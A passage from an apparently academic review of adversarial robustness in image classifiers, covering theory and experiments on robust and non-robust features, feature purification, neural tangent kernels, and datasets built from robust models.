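However, using adversarial examples is not enough. Tsilivis and Kempe used them to rank their kernel features and still failed on MNIST. They scored each feature separately and could only keep or delete it as a whole. Walter and colleagues and Sehwag and colleagues instead minimised the adversarial loss of the complete network, and their methods could change the features inside it. Both differences may have mattered, and no experiment here separates them. Applying HYDRA's kind of search to a sum of fixed kernel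 features could do so, because it would use the adversarial loss to select the features together without changing any of them.

Pruning and normalisation tuning address the retraining question introduced at the start. Their results suggest that a standard network contains enough to achieve moderate robustness if adversarial examples guide how it is reused. They don't show that the network already contained a robust classifier that one could uncover by removing everything else.

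These methods also require adversarial examples, although generating them may take less computation. In their main pruning experiments, Sehwag and colleagues needed only 20 passes through the training data to choose the weights, compared with 100 for the initial training. Even five passes gave most of the benefit.

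## When can selection succeed in theory, and when does it fail?

When selection fails on photographs, it is hard to know why, because nobody has a complete list of their robust features. With synthetic data, researchers can choose the features and prove what each method will achieve. Tsipras and colleagues built a dataset on which selection works. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, built one on which it cannot work, even though a perfectly robust classifier exists.

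### One strong feature and many weak ones

The toy example in earlier sections is a special case of a model by Tsipras and colleagues. In their model, the strong coordinate matches the label $y$ with probability $p$, and each of the $d$ weak coordinates has mean $\eta y$ and variance 1.

The average of the weak coordinates has mean $\eta y$ and standard deviation $1/\sqrt d$, so its sign is correct with probability $F(\eta\sqrt d)$, where $F$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of $2\eta$ can move the mean to $-\eta y$, which reduces the accuracy to $F(-\eta\sqrt d)$.

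With a weaker signal than in the earlier table ($\eta=0.03$ instead of $0.04$), $d=10{,}000$ and $p=0.95$, the average has a clean accuracy of $F(3)=99.87\%$. Shifting each coordinate by 0.06 reduces it to 0.13%. The strong coordinate alone has an accuracy of 95% with or without the shift.

No classifier can have both the 99.87% and the robustness. To get more than 95% on clean data, a classifier must sometimes follow the weak coordinates when the strong one is wrong. Now suppose an attacker takes an ordinary +1 input, whose strong coordinate is +1, and shifts its weak coordinates so that they look like those of a −1 input. The result looks exactly like an unaltered −1 input with a misleading strong coordinate. A classifier that gets the unaltered input right will therefore get the attacked one wrong. Inputs with a correct strong coordinate are 19 times as common as the others, so a small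 gain in clean accuracy costs a lot of robust accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues prove that a classifier with a clean error of $\delta$ has a robust accuracy of at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta = 19\,\delta .$$

The limit is 76% at 96% clean accuracy and about 2.6% at 99.87%. It holds for every classifier and any amount of training data.

### What the theorem on adversarial training covers

Tsipras and colleagues also prove that standard training gives a linear classifier less than 1% robust accuracy on such data, whereas adversarial training matches the strong coordinate's accuracy, $p$. This theorem is narrower than the limit above. It covers soft-margin support vector machines whose weight vector has Euclidean length 1 and which minimise the expected loss over the whole distribution, so there is no sampling error. It requires $\eta\ge4/\sqrt d$, $p\le0.975$ and an ℓ∞ budget of at least $2\eta$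 but below 1.

With 10,000 weak coordinates, the first condition requires $\eta$ to be at least 0.04. The example with $\eta=0.03$ is slightly below this threshold, but the limit of $19\delta$ still applies to it.

The proof compares what each weight contributes with what it costs. A standard classifier gains from every weak coordinate, and by symmetry it gives them all the same weight. Together they outweigh the strong coordinate. For a linear classifier, the worst attack turns the loss into

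$$\mathbb E\big[\max(0,\;1-y\,w^\top x+\varepsilon\|w\|_1)\big].$$

A unit of weight on a weak coordinate now adds $\eta$ to the average score of the correct class but lets the attacker subtract at least $2\eta$. Adversarial training therefore sets the weight to zero, which makes it a form of feature selection in this model.

A small model trained on synthetic data behaves the same way. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026), 70 of the known features were non-robust by design, and adversarial training dropped exactly those 70, even in settings where standard training kept every feature.

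### Robustness from standard training

Tsipras and colleagues conclude from their theorem that adversarial training is necessary for non-trivial robust accuracy in this setting. Yet in their MNIST experiment, which classified 5s and 7s at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2, standard training on only the pixels that correlate well with the label produced a robust classifier. With all the pixels, standard training gave 14.95% robust accuracy on the test images and adversarial training gave 74.65%. With few enough pixels, standard training gave a more robust classifier than adversarial training did.

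The loss above explains this choice of pixels. A pixel helps under attack only if its correlation with the label is at least as large as the budget, $|\mathbb E[y\,x_i]|\ge\varepsilon$. If the two classes are equally common, a pixel is therefore useful at a budget of 0.2 only if its average brightness differs by at least 0.4 between 5s and 7s.

The two results are compatible because the theorem assumes that the classifier can use every coordinate, in which case minimising the ordinary loss leads to a fragile classifier. The MNIST experiment keeps the ordinary loss but removes the fragile inputs before training. In the synthetic model, the same step would leave only the strong coordinate, and standard training would then reach 95% clean and robust accuracy. So the theorem shows that the classifier must be prevented from relying on the weak coordinates. Adversarial training is one way to do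 this. Selecting the inputs is another, but it requires knowing the attacker's budget to decide which inputs to remove.

Selection also has an unusual advantage in both cases, because one can judge each coordinate separately without missing much. An ℓ∞ attacker can change every coordinate by the full budget regardless of what happens to the others, so the damage to a linear score is the sum of the damage through each coordinate. A trained network's features can't be judged separately in this way because they all depend on the same pixels.

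### The norm decides which feature is robust

The strong coordinate is the robust one only because the attacker has an ℓ∞ budget. If a linear classifier with weights $w$ gives the correct class a lead of $m$, the smallest change that removes the lead has size

$$\frac{m}{\|w\|_1}\ \text{ in the ℓ∞ norm,}\qquad \frac{m}{\|w\|_2}\ \text{ in the ℓ2 norm.}$$

An average of 10,000 coordinates gives each a weight of 0.0001, so the weights have an ℓ1 norm of 1 but an ℓ2 norm of only 0.01. To erase the average's typical lead of 0.03, an ℓ∞ attacker needs to change each coordinate by only 0.03, while an ℓ2 attacker needs a total change of length 3. The strong coordinate fails at 1 in either norm. At an ℓ2 budget of 1.1, the average therefore typically withstands the attack and the strong coordinate fails, the reverse of what happens at ℓ∞ budgets between 0.03 and 1.

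| Feature ($\eta=0.03$) | No attack | ℓ∞ budget 0.06 | ℓ2 budget 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong coordinate | 95% | 95% | 0% |
| Average of the weak coordinates | 99.87% | 0.13% | 97.1% |

In *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, Steunou, Druilhe and Saue (2025) use these two formulas to argue for sparse features, which depend on few pixels, because they tend to have smaller norms. To test this on MNIST and a two-class version of CIFAR-10, they trained small networks on either sparse linear features or linear features that depend on every pixel. The networks with sparse features lost accuracy more slowly under attack.

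### Robust features without a trained model

Selection can only use the features that someone provides, and they need not come from a standard model. Garg, Sharan and colleagues (2018), in *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features*, derive features from the distances between data points and ignore the labels. They connect two points if the distance between them is below a threshold $T$, and then give each point $i$ a number $v_i$ by solving

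$$\min_v\sum_{(i,j)\ \text{connected}}(v_i-v_j)^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_i v_i=0,\;\;\sum_i v_i^2=1 .$$

Connected points get similar numbers, and the constraints prevent all points from getting the same number. If the data form two clusters that are far apart relative to the perturbation budget, the feature takes one value on each cluster, and no permitted perturbation can move a point from one cluster to the other.

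The method can succeed where adversarial training struggles. Suppose one class lies on a sphere of radius 1 and the other on a larger sphere around the same centre. In high dimensions, two random points on a sphere of radius $r$ are almost always about $r\sqrt2$ apart. A threshold slightly above $\sqrt2$ therefore connects the inner points to each other and leaves the outer ones isolated. Garg and colleagues prove that a linear classifier on the resulting features makes almost no errors, even when an attack can move each point by up to an eighth of the gap between the spheres. Earlier work had found it extremely difficult to train robust networks on this data. However, choosing the threshold this way requires knowing the radius of the inner sphere.

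The evidence from real images is much weaker. On MNIST, a linear classifier using 20 such features beat a small adversarially trained network at large perturbations, but Garg and colleagues made the adversarial examples to fool the network. They did not attack their own classifier directly because its gradients required too much computation.

Because the method ignores the labels, it can also produce features that are robust but useless for the task. *Extracting robust and accurate features via a robust information bottleneck* (Pensia, Jog and Loh, 2019) therefore minimises the error in predicting the label from a feature $T$, plus a penalty on how sensitive $T$ is to small changes in the input. If $T$ is a weighted sum of the inputs plus fixed random noise, the penalty is the sum of the squared weights, which is commonly used to regularise ordinary models.

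### No Free Robustness

In all these cases, robust features predict the label well enough for a method to find them. Prach and Lampert's "No Free Robustness" theorem describes data in which the robust features determine the label completely, but no method can learn this relationship from the available examples.

For a training set of $n$ examples, they use $d=\lceil\log_2 n\rceil+7$ coordinates. The first $d-1$ are +1 or −1, independently and with equal probability. A rule $\phi$ assigns a label to every possible combination of these values, and the last coordinate is a tiny copy of that label:

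$$x_d=\delta\,\phi(x_1,\dots,x_{d-1}),\qquad y=\mathrm{sign}(x_d).$$

Each possible rule gives a different classification problem. They prove three things about this family of problems:

- A classifier with 100% robust accuracy exists for each one. It takes the signs of the first $d-1$ coordinates and looks up the label in $\phi$, so no perturbation smaller than 1 affects it.
- An accurate classifier is easy to learn, since the sign of $x_d$ is always right on clean data.
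- Averaged over all the rules, every learning method has less than 51% robust accuracy.

The proof of the last claim uses an attacker who sets $x_d$ to zero, so the classifier must rely on the other coordinates. It can memorize the labels of combinations that appeared in the training set. For any other combination it can only guess, because the rules include every possible way of assigning labels and the training data therefore contain no information about that combination's label.

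With 50,000 training examples, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set, $d$ is 23. The first 22 coordinates have about 4.2 million combinations, and the training set contains at most 1.2% of them. Even a classifier that memorizes every combination in the training set has an average robust accuracy of at most 50.6%.

Ranking the coordinates would not help, because for a typical rule each robust coordinate has a correlation of only about 0.0005 with the label. All 22 together determine the label, but the predictions of a classifier trained on them are still guesses for combinations absent from the training data. The next table compares this model with the one by Tsipras and colleagues, at budgets large enough to reverse the fragile features but too small to affect the robust ones.

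| | Tsipras and colleagues | Prach and Lampert, 50,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Robust coordinates | 1 | 22 |
| Accuracy of one robust coordinate | 95% | about 50% |
| Best possible robust accuracy | 95% | 100% |
| Robust accuracy of the easily learned classifier | below 1% | 0% |
| Robust accuracy after training on the robust coordinates only | 95% | at most 50.6% on average |
| Robust accuracy of adversarial training | 95% | at most 50.6% on average |

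The failure in the right-hand column therefore affects adversarial training and every other method that has only these examples, as well as selection. But the result is an average over all rules, most of which are completely irregular. If the real rule is simple, a method that favours simple rules may find it, so the theorem alone doesn't show that images pose the same problem.

### Does robustness always need more data?

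Prach and Lampert also prove an upper bound on the number of training examples needed. If some classifier is robust to ℓ∞ changes of size $\delta$ on data with coordinates between 0 and 1, then $37\lceil1/\delta\rceil^d$ training examples are enough for 99% robust accuracy against changes of size $\delta/2$. The method copies the label of the nearest training example. The number of examples grows exponentially with the dimension $d$, so the guarantee has no practical use for images.

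Other theory suggests that robust learning needs extra data because the robust rule is complicated. The VC dimension of a set of classifiers is the largest number of points that they can label in every possible way. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, prove that if a set contains a robust classifier, learning one as good takes at most a constant factor more examples than ordinary learning needs in the worst case for a set with the same VC dimension. Robust learning is harder in the example above because the accurate but fragile classifier uses one fixed function, whereas the only robust classifiers belong to the set of all rules, which has a VC dimension of 4.2 million.

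The guarantee does not apply to ordinary adversarial training, which can fail even on sets with a VC dimension of 1. Hanneke and Shaeiri instead train many robust classifiers on random subsets of the data and combine their votes. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (2026) also uses this kind of voting. It notes that adversarial training often does much better on its training data than on new data.

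Computation can be an obstacle even with enough examples. *Rearchitecting Classification Frameworks For Increased Robustness* (2019) describes a construction by Degwekar and colleagues in which one bit reveals the class but an attacker can flip it. The remaining bits encode the class in encrypted form. A robust classifier exists, but no efficient algorithm can find it without the key.

### Principal components of CIFAR-10

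To test whether real images resemble their construction, Prach and Lampert split CIFAR-10 images into their 3,072 principal components, which are perpendicular directions in pixel space, ordered by how much the images vary along them. They created reduced datasets by keeping different groups of components. On each dataset, they trained a standard convolutional network and a 1-Lipschitz network, whose output can never change by more than its input.

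The 1-Lipschitz network's certified robust accuracy is the share of images it provably classifies correctly under every permitted change. This is a lower bound on its true robust accuracy. The ℓ2 budget was 36/255, or about 0.14.

| Components kept | Share of variance | Standard network, clean test accuracy | 1-Lipschitz network, certified robust test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 72% | 43% | 31% |
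| 1–512 | 98% | 91% | 61% |
| 513–3,072 | 2% | 85% | 9% |
| 1–16 and 513–3,072 | 74% | 86% | 35% |
| All | 100% | 94% | 62% |

The components after the first 512 hold 2% of the variance, yet a standard network can classify 85% of test images correctly from them. Accuracy was still 39% using just the last 1,024, which hold 0.02% of the variance. Like the tiny coordinate in the theorem, these directions help with ordinary classification but are of little use for robust classification.

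The first 16 components vary much more, but they generalise poorly. The standard network classified 99% of its training images correctly from them, but only 43% of the test images. When the low-variance components were included too, one network reached 86% clean accuracy and another, trained separately, reached 35% certified robust accuracy. Prach and Lampert take these results as a sign that CIFAR-10 shares some characteristics with the setting of their theorem.

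The resemblance is only partial. Components 17 to 512, which were removed to create the combined dataset, turn out to matter most for robustness. Adding them to the first 16 raises certified robust accuracy from 31% to 61%, almost the same as with all the components. Unaltered CIFAR-10 therefore contains robust information that generalises. The first 16 components may also be too blurry to identify the object, however many training images there are, whereas the robust coordinates in the theorem always determine the label.

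A low share of variance doesn't by itself rule out robustness. CIFAR-10 pixels have a standard deviation of roughly 0.25, so 2% of the total variance corresponds to a typical length of about 2, which is 14 times the budget. The 9% certified accuracy is more direct evidence against robustness, but it comes from only one type of network. The argument from size is stronger for the last 1,024 components, whose typical length is only about 0.2.

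### How much more data would help?

Prach and Lampert also trained on subsets of CIFAR-10 of different sizes, with more passes through the smaller ones to keep computation equal. Each doubling of the data raised certified robust accuracy by about five percentage points. On CIFAR-100, accuracy stayed near chance on small subsets and rose on larger ones, while on MNIST it levelled off near the maximum. Increasing computation alone helped much less.

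The 1-Lipschitz networks could fit the CIFAR-10 training images almost perfectly, and robustly, but did much worse on test images, so lack of capacity was not the main obstacle. This matches the theorem, in which a classifier can memorise the robust labels without being able to predict new ones.

If the five-point gain continued, going from 62% to 95% would take about 100 times as many images, or around five million. That is probably optimistic, because the gains for Prach and Lampert's 1-Lipschitz models eventually shrank when they added up to a million artificially generated images. The best published 1-Lipschitz model at the time, which used generated data and more carefully designed training, reached 78.1%. Collecting enough data for the nearest-neighbour method to work is infeasible, since Prach and Lampert estimate that it would take at least $10^{31}$ images for a typical test image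 to have a training image within a distance of about 1.

### Features of the data and features of a model

Principal components are computed from the images alone, so Prach and Lampert's tests show which parts of the images allow accurate or robust classification after new training. They don't show what would happen if one deleted features from a finished standard model. A network's features can combine many components non-linearly, so a single feature may depend on both high-variance and low-variance components. Kernel features, unlike principal components, depend on the network's architecture and the labels as well as the images.

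Some studies do connect the components to trained models. Low-variance components can influence a linear classifier's decisions only if it gives them large weights, which an ℓ2 attacker can exploit. *Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations* (2017) found this pattern of weights and reports that training on only the high-variance components made a linear classifier considerably more robust, with a small loss of accuracy. *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (2023) found that attacks restricted to low-variance components also succeed against undefended neural networks. But lower variance does not always mean greater fragility. According to *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024), the top components contribute very little to adversarial perturbations, but the middle ones seem to contribute more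 individually than the lowest. Under an ℓ∞ attack, the direction with the most variance can be the fragile one, as in the earlier toy data.

On CIFAR-10, the standard network trained on the first 512 components had 91% clean accuracy, but Prach and Lampert do not report its accuracy under attack. That result would show whether removing the low-variance directions makes standard training any more robust, or whether the 61% depended entirely on the 1-Lipschitz network.

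## What does adversarial training change in the features?

In the linear toy model from the previous section, adversarial training only selects among fixed coordinates. A neural network also learns its features, so adversarial training could repair features that standard training got almost right or build ones that it never learned. Selection can work only if the robust features already exist in a usable form.

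### Feature purification

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, argue that adversarial training mainly cleans a small part of each feature that standard training has produced. In their account, it neither learns new robust features nor removes non-robust ones. They define a feature as the weight vector of a hidden neuron, which is the pattern the neuron responds to.

They prove this for synthetic data that follow a sparse coding model, in which each input combines a few patterns from a long list:

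$$x=\sum_{j=1}^d z_jM_j+\xi,\qquad y=\mathrm{sign}\Big(\sum_{j=1}^d w^\star_j z_j\Big).$$

The patterns $M_j$ are perpendicular unit vectors, and $\xi$ is noise. Only about $k$ of the $d$ coefficients $z_j$ are non-zero, with $k$ below $\sqrt d$, and their absolute values are between $1/\sqrt k$ and 1. The weights $w^\star_j$ are similar in size, so every pattern matters about equally for the label.

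The network has one hidden layer, and each neuron has a threshold $b$. A neuron with weights $w$ outputs

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(w^\top x-b)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-w^\top x-b),$$

which is zero unless $w^\top x$ is larger than $b$ or smaller than $-b$. The sign of the sum of these outputs is the prediction.

After standard training, many of the neurons have weights that, up to scale, look like this:

$$w\approx M_j+\Theta\Big(\frac kd\Big)\sum_{j'\neq j}w^\star_{j'}M_{j'} .$$

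Here $\Theta(k/d)$ is a number roughly proportional to $k/d$. The main direction $M_j$ is a robust feature. Allen-Zhu and Li call the rest a dense mixture because it contains a tiny amount of every other pattern.

A clean input contains only about $k$ patterns, and their signs vary, so the mixture barely responds to it. An attacker can add a little of all $d$ patterns, each with the most harmful sign, so that the mixture's tiny responses to them add up.

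### How a million tiny components add up

Suppose there are 1,000,000 patterns, each with its own neuron, and an input contains 400 of them. The mixture then contains 400/1,000,000 = 0.0004 of each pattern. Let every $w^\star_j$ equal 1 and the threshold be 0.025. An input with 210 coefficients of +0.05 and 190 of −0.05 has length 1, and its coefficients sum to 1, so its label is +1.

On this input, a neuron whose pattern is present receives +0.05 or −0.05 through its main direction and about 0.0004 through the mixture. The other 999,600 neurons receive only that mixture term, which is far below the threshold, so they output zero.

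An attacker subtracts 0.00001 of every pattern. This change has a length of 0.01, or 1% of the input's length. It shifts each neuron by 0.00001 through the main direction, but by 0.0004 × 1,000,000 × 0.00001 = 0.004 through the mixture. Across the 400 active neurons, this lowers the score by 1.6.

| Classifier | Clean score | Score after this attack | Shortest change that reverses the prediction |
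|---|---|---|---|
| Linear sum of all coefficients | 1.00 | −9.00 | 0.001 |
| Neurons with the mixture | 0.66 | −0.94 | 0.004 |
| Neurons without the mixture | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.025 |

The linear classifier is the most fragile because it adds up all million small changes directly. Thresholds block the changes to absent patterns, but in the mixture these changes still pass through neurons that are already active.

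In this example, the mixture has length 0.4 and the main direction has length 1. The mixture's relative length is about $k/\sqrt d$, which in Allen-Zhu and Li's setting goes to zero as $d$ grows.

### Where the mixture comes from and what removes it

Gradient descent moves each neuron towards the direction that correlates with the label on average. In these data that direction is $\sum_j w^\star_jM_j$, so every update adds a little of this mixture. Because the mixture hardly affects clean predictions, the ordinary loss provides almost no gradient to remove it. Even neurons that start as pure patterns acquire the mixture if standard training continues.

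The result holds even with unlimited training data, weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and very long training, so overfitting is not the cause. A network of pure neurons would also minimise the ordinary loss, but gradient descent does not reach it. The mixture's direction depends on the data, not the random starting weights, which would explain why the same perturbations often fool separately trained networks.

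During adversarial training, the adversarial examples contain the dense direction, so the mixture raises the loss and gradient descent shrinks it. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that adversarial training, starting from the standard network, reaches near-perfect accuracy against all ℓ2 perturbations up to a size at which the standard network almost always fails. The squared norm of the weight change is a vanishing fraction of the squared norm of the weights. Training with a one-step attack is enough for this result, although Mądry and colleagues found that it can fail on real images when the perturbations are large.

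### Why deleting neurons does not remove the mixture

Deleting a random half of the neurons in the example would, on average, lower the clean score from 0.66 to 0.33 and the damage from 1.6 to 0.8, so the attack would still succeed. Ranking the neurons by robustness would not help, because they all contain the same mixture. Each deletion also removes a main direction that the label depends on. Springer and colleagues' entangled features present a similar difficulty.

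Editing the weights inside each neuron could remove the mixture without adversarial training. In this idealised example, subtracting the one shared direction from every neuron would be enough. But the general theorem only limits the size of the small components and does not guarantee that they are the same in every neuron, and in a deep network one would first have to find the right directions. Purification may also explain why retraining only the normalisation layers gave limited robustness, since rescaling a channel cannot change the pattern its filter responds to.

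Kernel features are more limited on these data. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that every classifier expressible by the NTK of their two-layer network, built from a polynomial number of random neurons, has a robust error of at least about 50%, even if a linear classifier can separate the clean data perfectly. This holds at an ℓ∞ budget of $1/k^{100}$, far smaller than the budget of about $1/k^{1.76}$ that the adversarially trained network withstands.

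On such data, no selection or reweighting of this kernel's features could do better than guessing, even when guided by adversarial examples, because the kernel cannot suppress small signals as trained neurons with thresholds can. The limitation seems less severe on real images, since selecting kernel features did give some robustness on cars versus airplanes.

Other theoretical work links fixed kernels to adversarial vulnerability. *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (Wang, Ullah and colleagues, 2022) shows that wide networks trained in the lazy regime remain vulnerable to a single gradient step on the input, even when they are guaranteed to generalise well. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) shows a similar result for two-layer networks in this regime that fit noisy training data and still predict well on clean inputs.

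### Signs of purification in real networks

To look for purification in practice, Allen-Zhu and Li compared the weights of individual neurons before and after adversarial training on CIFAR-10. For a 34-layer ResNet, they examined one layer at a time:

1. They adversarially trained the whole network for 50 passes through the data.
2. They froze the layers before the chosen one and gave the chosen layer and all later layers new random weights.
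3. They trained these layers on clean images for 50 passes.
4. They then trained the same layers adversarially, until accuracy matched that of the original robust network.

After step 3, the networks had more than 80% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. After step 4, they had more than 65% clean and 42% robust accuracy, at an ℓ2 budget of 1. Allen-Zhu and Li report that most neurons' weights kept a high cosine similarity (e.g. 0.8) to their standard-trained values but had a low similarity (e.g. 0.2) to their random starting values.

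A similarity of 0.8 still allows a substantial change, since 36% of the new vector's squared length lies outside the old direction. The procedure also favours small changes, because Allen-Zhu and Li stopped step 4 early to keep neurons from changing too much or even swapping places, which can happen in longer training. The results therefore show that modest changes to each neuron can be enough, but not that adversarial training from random weights produces the same features.

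The early layers came from a robust network, but standard training of the later layers removed all of its robustness, hence the 0% after step 3. Robust early features are therefore not enough if standard training determines how the network uses them.

They also compared starting points for adversarial training of the whole network. Starting from random weights gave 45.7% robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and 71.6% clean accuracy, while starting from standard-trained weights gave 46.0% and 73.7%. Adversarial training can therefore start from standard features, but this hardly improves the final robustness over random weights.

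### When standard training barely learns the robust features

Li and Li (2025), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, reach a different conclusion about which features a network has after standard training. Yuanzhi Li co-authored both theories, which differ mainly in their assumptions about the data.

Each image in their model consists of $P$ patches. Every class $y$ has a robust pattern $u_y$ and a non-robust pattern $v_y$, and each patch contains one of them plus noise:

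$$x_p=\alpha_pu_y+\xi_p\quad\text{or}\quad x_p=\beta_pv_y+\xi_p .$$

The robust pattern is much stronger than the non-robust one ($\alpha_p\gg\beta_p$) but appears in few patches, such as those that show a cat's ears. The non-robust pattern is faint and appears in most patches. The attacker's ℓ∞ budget is large enough to replace the non-robust pattern with another class's non-robust pattern, but too small to erase the robust one.

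The learner is a two-layer convolutional network. Let $A$ be how strongly a filter responds to the robust pattern and $B$ how strongly it responds to the non-robust one. Early in standard training, with an activation function that is cubic near zero, the two grow in proportion to

$$A^2\sum_{\text{robust patches}}\alpha_p^3\qquad\text{and}\qquad B^2\sum_{\text{non-robust patches}}\beta_p^3 .$$

Li and Li assume that the second sum is much larger than the first. The non-robust response therefore grows faster. Once it classifies the training images correctly, the loss gradient almost vanishes, so the robust response stays small. They prove that the resulting network has near-perfect clean accuracy and almost no robust accuracy. An attacker can fool the network with a perturbation that swaps the faint patterns, without knowing its weights.

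The simulation used one robust patch with strength 2 and 15 non-robust patches with strength 1. The sum of cubed strengths is 8 for the robust patch and 15 for the non-robust patches, so the non-robust patches have the advantage. An attacker with the simulated budget of 1.2 can erase a pattern of strength 1 but can only reduce one of strength 2 to 0.8. Under a full attack, the robust patch still contributes 0.8³ ≈ 0.5, while the non-robust patches contribute nothing towards the right class.

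Adversarial training reverses the order only after a delay. Li and Li use a one-step attack whose size depends on the network's gradient, so it is weak while the network's responses are small. The non-robust response grows first, until the attack is strong enough to cancel the faint patterns. The non-robust response then stops growing, while the robust one continues to grow. In the simulation, this switch came after about 150 of 1,000 passes. Until then, the network had perfect clean accuracy and zero robust accuracy. Li and Li prove that adversarial training from random weights ends with near-perfect robust accuracy on such data.

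Under this theory, the standard network has barely learned the robust patterns, so there would be little to select. Under purification, the standard network has already learned most of each robust feature, but in neurons that also contain the mixture. Both theories therefore predict that deleting whole neurons will not produce a good robust classifier.

Li and Li also tested their account on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. They reconstructed each image from a network's internal responses, much as Springer and colleagues did. They used an adversarially trained network to make a "robust" version and a standard network to make a "non-robust" one. During standard training, accuracy was higher on the non-robust versions, and during adversarial training it was higher on the robust ones. This is partly to be expected from how they made the images, since standard networks probably resemble each other more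 than they resemble robust ones.

Springer and colleagues found that standard networks responded to many of the patterns that robust networks use, which suggests that the theorem overstates the gap for real images. This overlap fits purification better. Li and Li note that their theory does not yet cover deeper networks or multi-step attacks such as PGD.

### How the kernel changes during adversarial training

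The neural tangent kernel (NTK) of a finite-width network changes during training, so it can also show whether adversarial training changes the features or only their weights. If adversarial training only reweighted existing kernel features, the kernel's eigenvalues would change but its eigenvectors would stay the same.

Tsilivis and Kempe tracked the empirical kernel of a deep convolutional network on all ten classes of CIFAR-10, under standard training and under PGD adversarial training at 8/255. They measured how far the kernel had rotated between times $s$ and $t$ by

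$$1-\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(\Theta_s\Theta_t^\top)}{\|\Theta_s\|_F\,\|\Theta_t\|_F},$$

where $\|\Theta\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the matrix's squared entries. The measure is 0 if the two kernels differ only in scale. They also measured how much of the kernel lies in its 20 largest eigenvalues:

$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{20}\lambda_i^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i^2}.$$

| | Standard training | Adversarial training |
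|---|---|---|
| Rotation | Fast at first, then slower | Faster and further at first |
| Settling | Later | After a few passes through the data |
| Size of the kernel | Keeps growing until late in training | Stops growing early, and ends orders of magnitude smaller |
| Share of the 20 largest eigenvalues | Lower | Significantly higher |

MNIST gave similar results. The part of the kernel with the largest eigenvalues also rotated substantially, so adversarial training changed the leading features as well as their relative weight. Tsilivis and Kempe conclude that adversarial training makes the model learn new robust features and rely more on the most robust ones. They suggest that the small kernel makes sense because its entries measure similarity, and a robust model's similarity estimates should be more conservative.

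The evidence that adversarial training changes the features is stronger than the evidence that the new leading features are robust. Tsilivis and Kempe found that features with large eigenvalues tend to be robust in fixed kernels from standard training, and they assume the same holds after adversarial training. They did not report attacks on the individual features of the adversarially trained kernel. They also computed that kernel on adversarial images, which change as the network changes, so part of the rotation may come from the images. Under the training formula given earlier, a larger eigenvalue makes a network learn a feature faster but does not by itself give the feature more weight in the fully trained model.

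*Evolution of Neural Tangent Kernels under Benign and Adversarial Training* (Loo, Hasani and colleagues, 2022) studied the same process in networks of finite width. According to *Rethinking Adversarial Training with Neural Tangent Kernel* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023), the 2022 study found that adversarial training makes the kernel converge much faster, to a different kernel that inherits the network's robustness. The new kernel's eigenvectors also correspond to patterns that are easier to interpret visually. This supports the view that adversarial training changes the features themselves.

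Li and colleagues tracked the kernel for longer, through 200 passes of training an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10. They computed it on 500 images after every pass, for standard training and three forms of adversarial training. In all four cases, it hardly changed from one pass to the next between pass 10 and pass 100, when they lowered the learning rate. Small changes could still add up over those 90 passes, and the rotation measure doesn't capture changes in size, so the kernel from standard training could have kept growing during this period.

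If the kernel settles early, the network should be almost linear in its parameters for the rest of adversarial training. Tsilivis and Kempe report that replacing the network with its linear approximation after the first few passes often gives similar performance. This is compatible with the negative results about fixed kernels because those kernels are fixed at their random starting values, while this one has already adapted to adversarial examples.

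### Adversarial training may never settle

Adversarial training does not always remove fragile features, even from a linear classifier. In *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues study a version in which the attacker finds the worst perturbation for the current classifier, the learner fits the best classifier to the perturbed data, and the two steps repeat.

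In the toy example, one of the weak coordinates has a mean of 0.04 for class +1, and the attack budget is 0.08. If the coordinate's weight is positive, the attacker shifts the mean to −0.04, and the best new weight is zero or negative. If the weight is negative, the attacker shifts the mean to 0.12, and the best new weight is zero or positive. The weight can keep changing sign forever. Balcan and colleagues prove that the classifier fails to converge when there are enough such coordinates and the regularisation parameter is large enough. It puts substantial weight on these coordinates in every round.

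The training objective itself is not the problem. If the attacker shifts the mean of every non-robust coordinate exactly to zero, the learner gains nothing from them and gives them zero weight. This is a Nash equilibrium, because neither side can do better by changing only its own choice. Balcan and colleagues prove that every equilibrium has the same classifier. Minimising the worst-case loss directly, as in Tsipras and colleagues' theorem, also gives every non-robust coordinate zero weight.

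On synthetic data with 10,000 training examples, the alternating method reached perfect clean accuracy but zero robust accuracy, and its weights kept fluctuating. Minimising the worst-case loss directly was more stable.

A learner that adapts fully to each round of adversarial examples can go on using fragile features indefinitely by reversing their signs. The theorem does not show that ordinary adversarial training fails in this way, because ordinary training takes only a small gradient step before it recomputes the attack. The proofs by Li and Li and by Allen-Zhu and Li that adversarial training succeeds both assume small steps.

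## Can a modified training set give robustness without adversarial training?

One can select features in the training data, instead of in a finished model, by altering the images once before training. A new network then trains on them in the ordinary way, without new adversarial examples being computed at every step. If the altered images contain no useful patterns that fail under attack, the network should have no such patterns to learn.

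### Images matched to a robust model

Ilyas and colleagues built such a training set from CIFAR-10. They first adversarially trained a 50-layer ResNet with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Let $g(x)$ be the activations of its last hidden layer. For each training image $x$ with label $y$, they did the following:

1. They picked another training image at random, whatever its class.
2. They adjusted its pixels by 1,000 steps of gradient descent to find an image $x_r$ whose activations were close to those of $x$:

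$$\min_{x_r}\|g(x_r)-g(x)\|_2 .$$

3. They stored $x_r$ with the label $y$.

Suppose $x$ shows a dog and the starting image shows a truck. After step 2, the robust network responds to $x_r$ much as it does to the dog. The fragile patterns that this network does not use should still come from the truck image. Since the starting images come from random classes, these patterns do not predict the label. The method assumes that gradient descent does not change these patterns.

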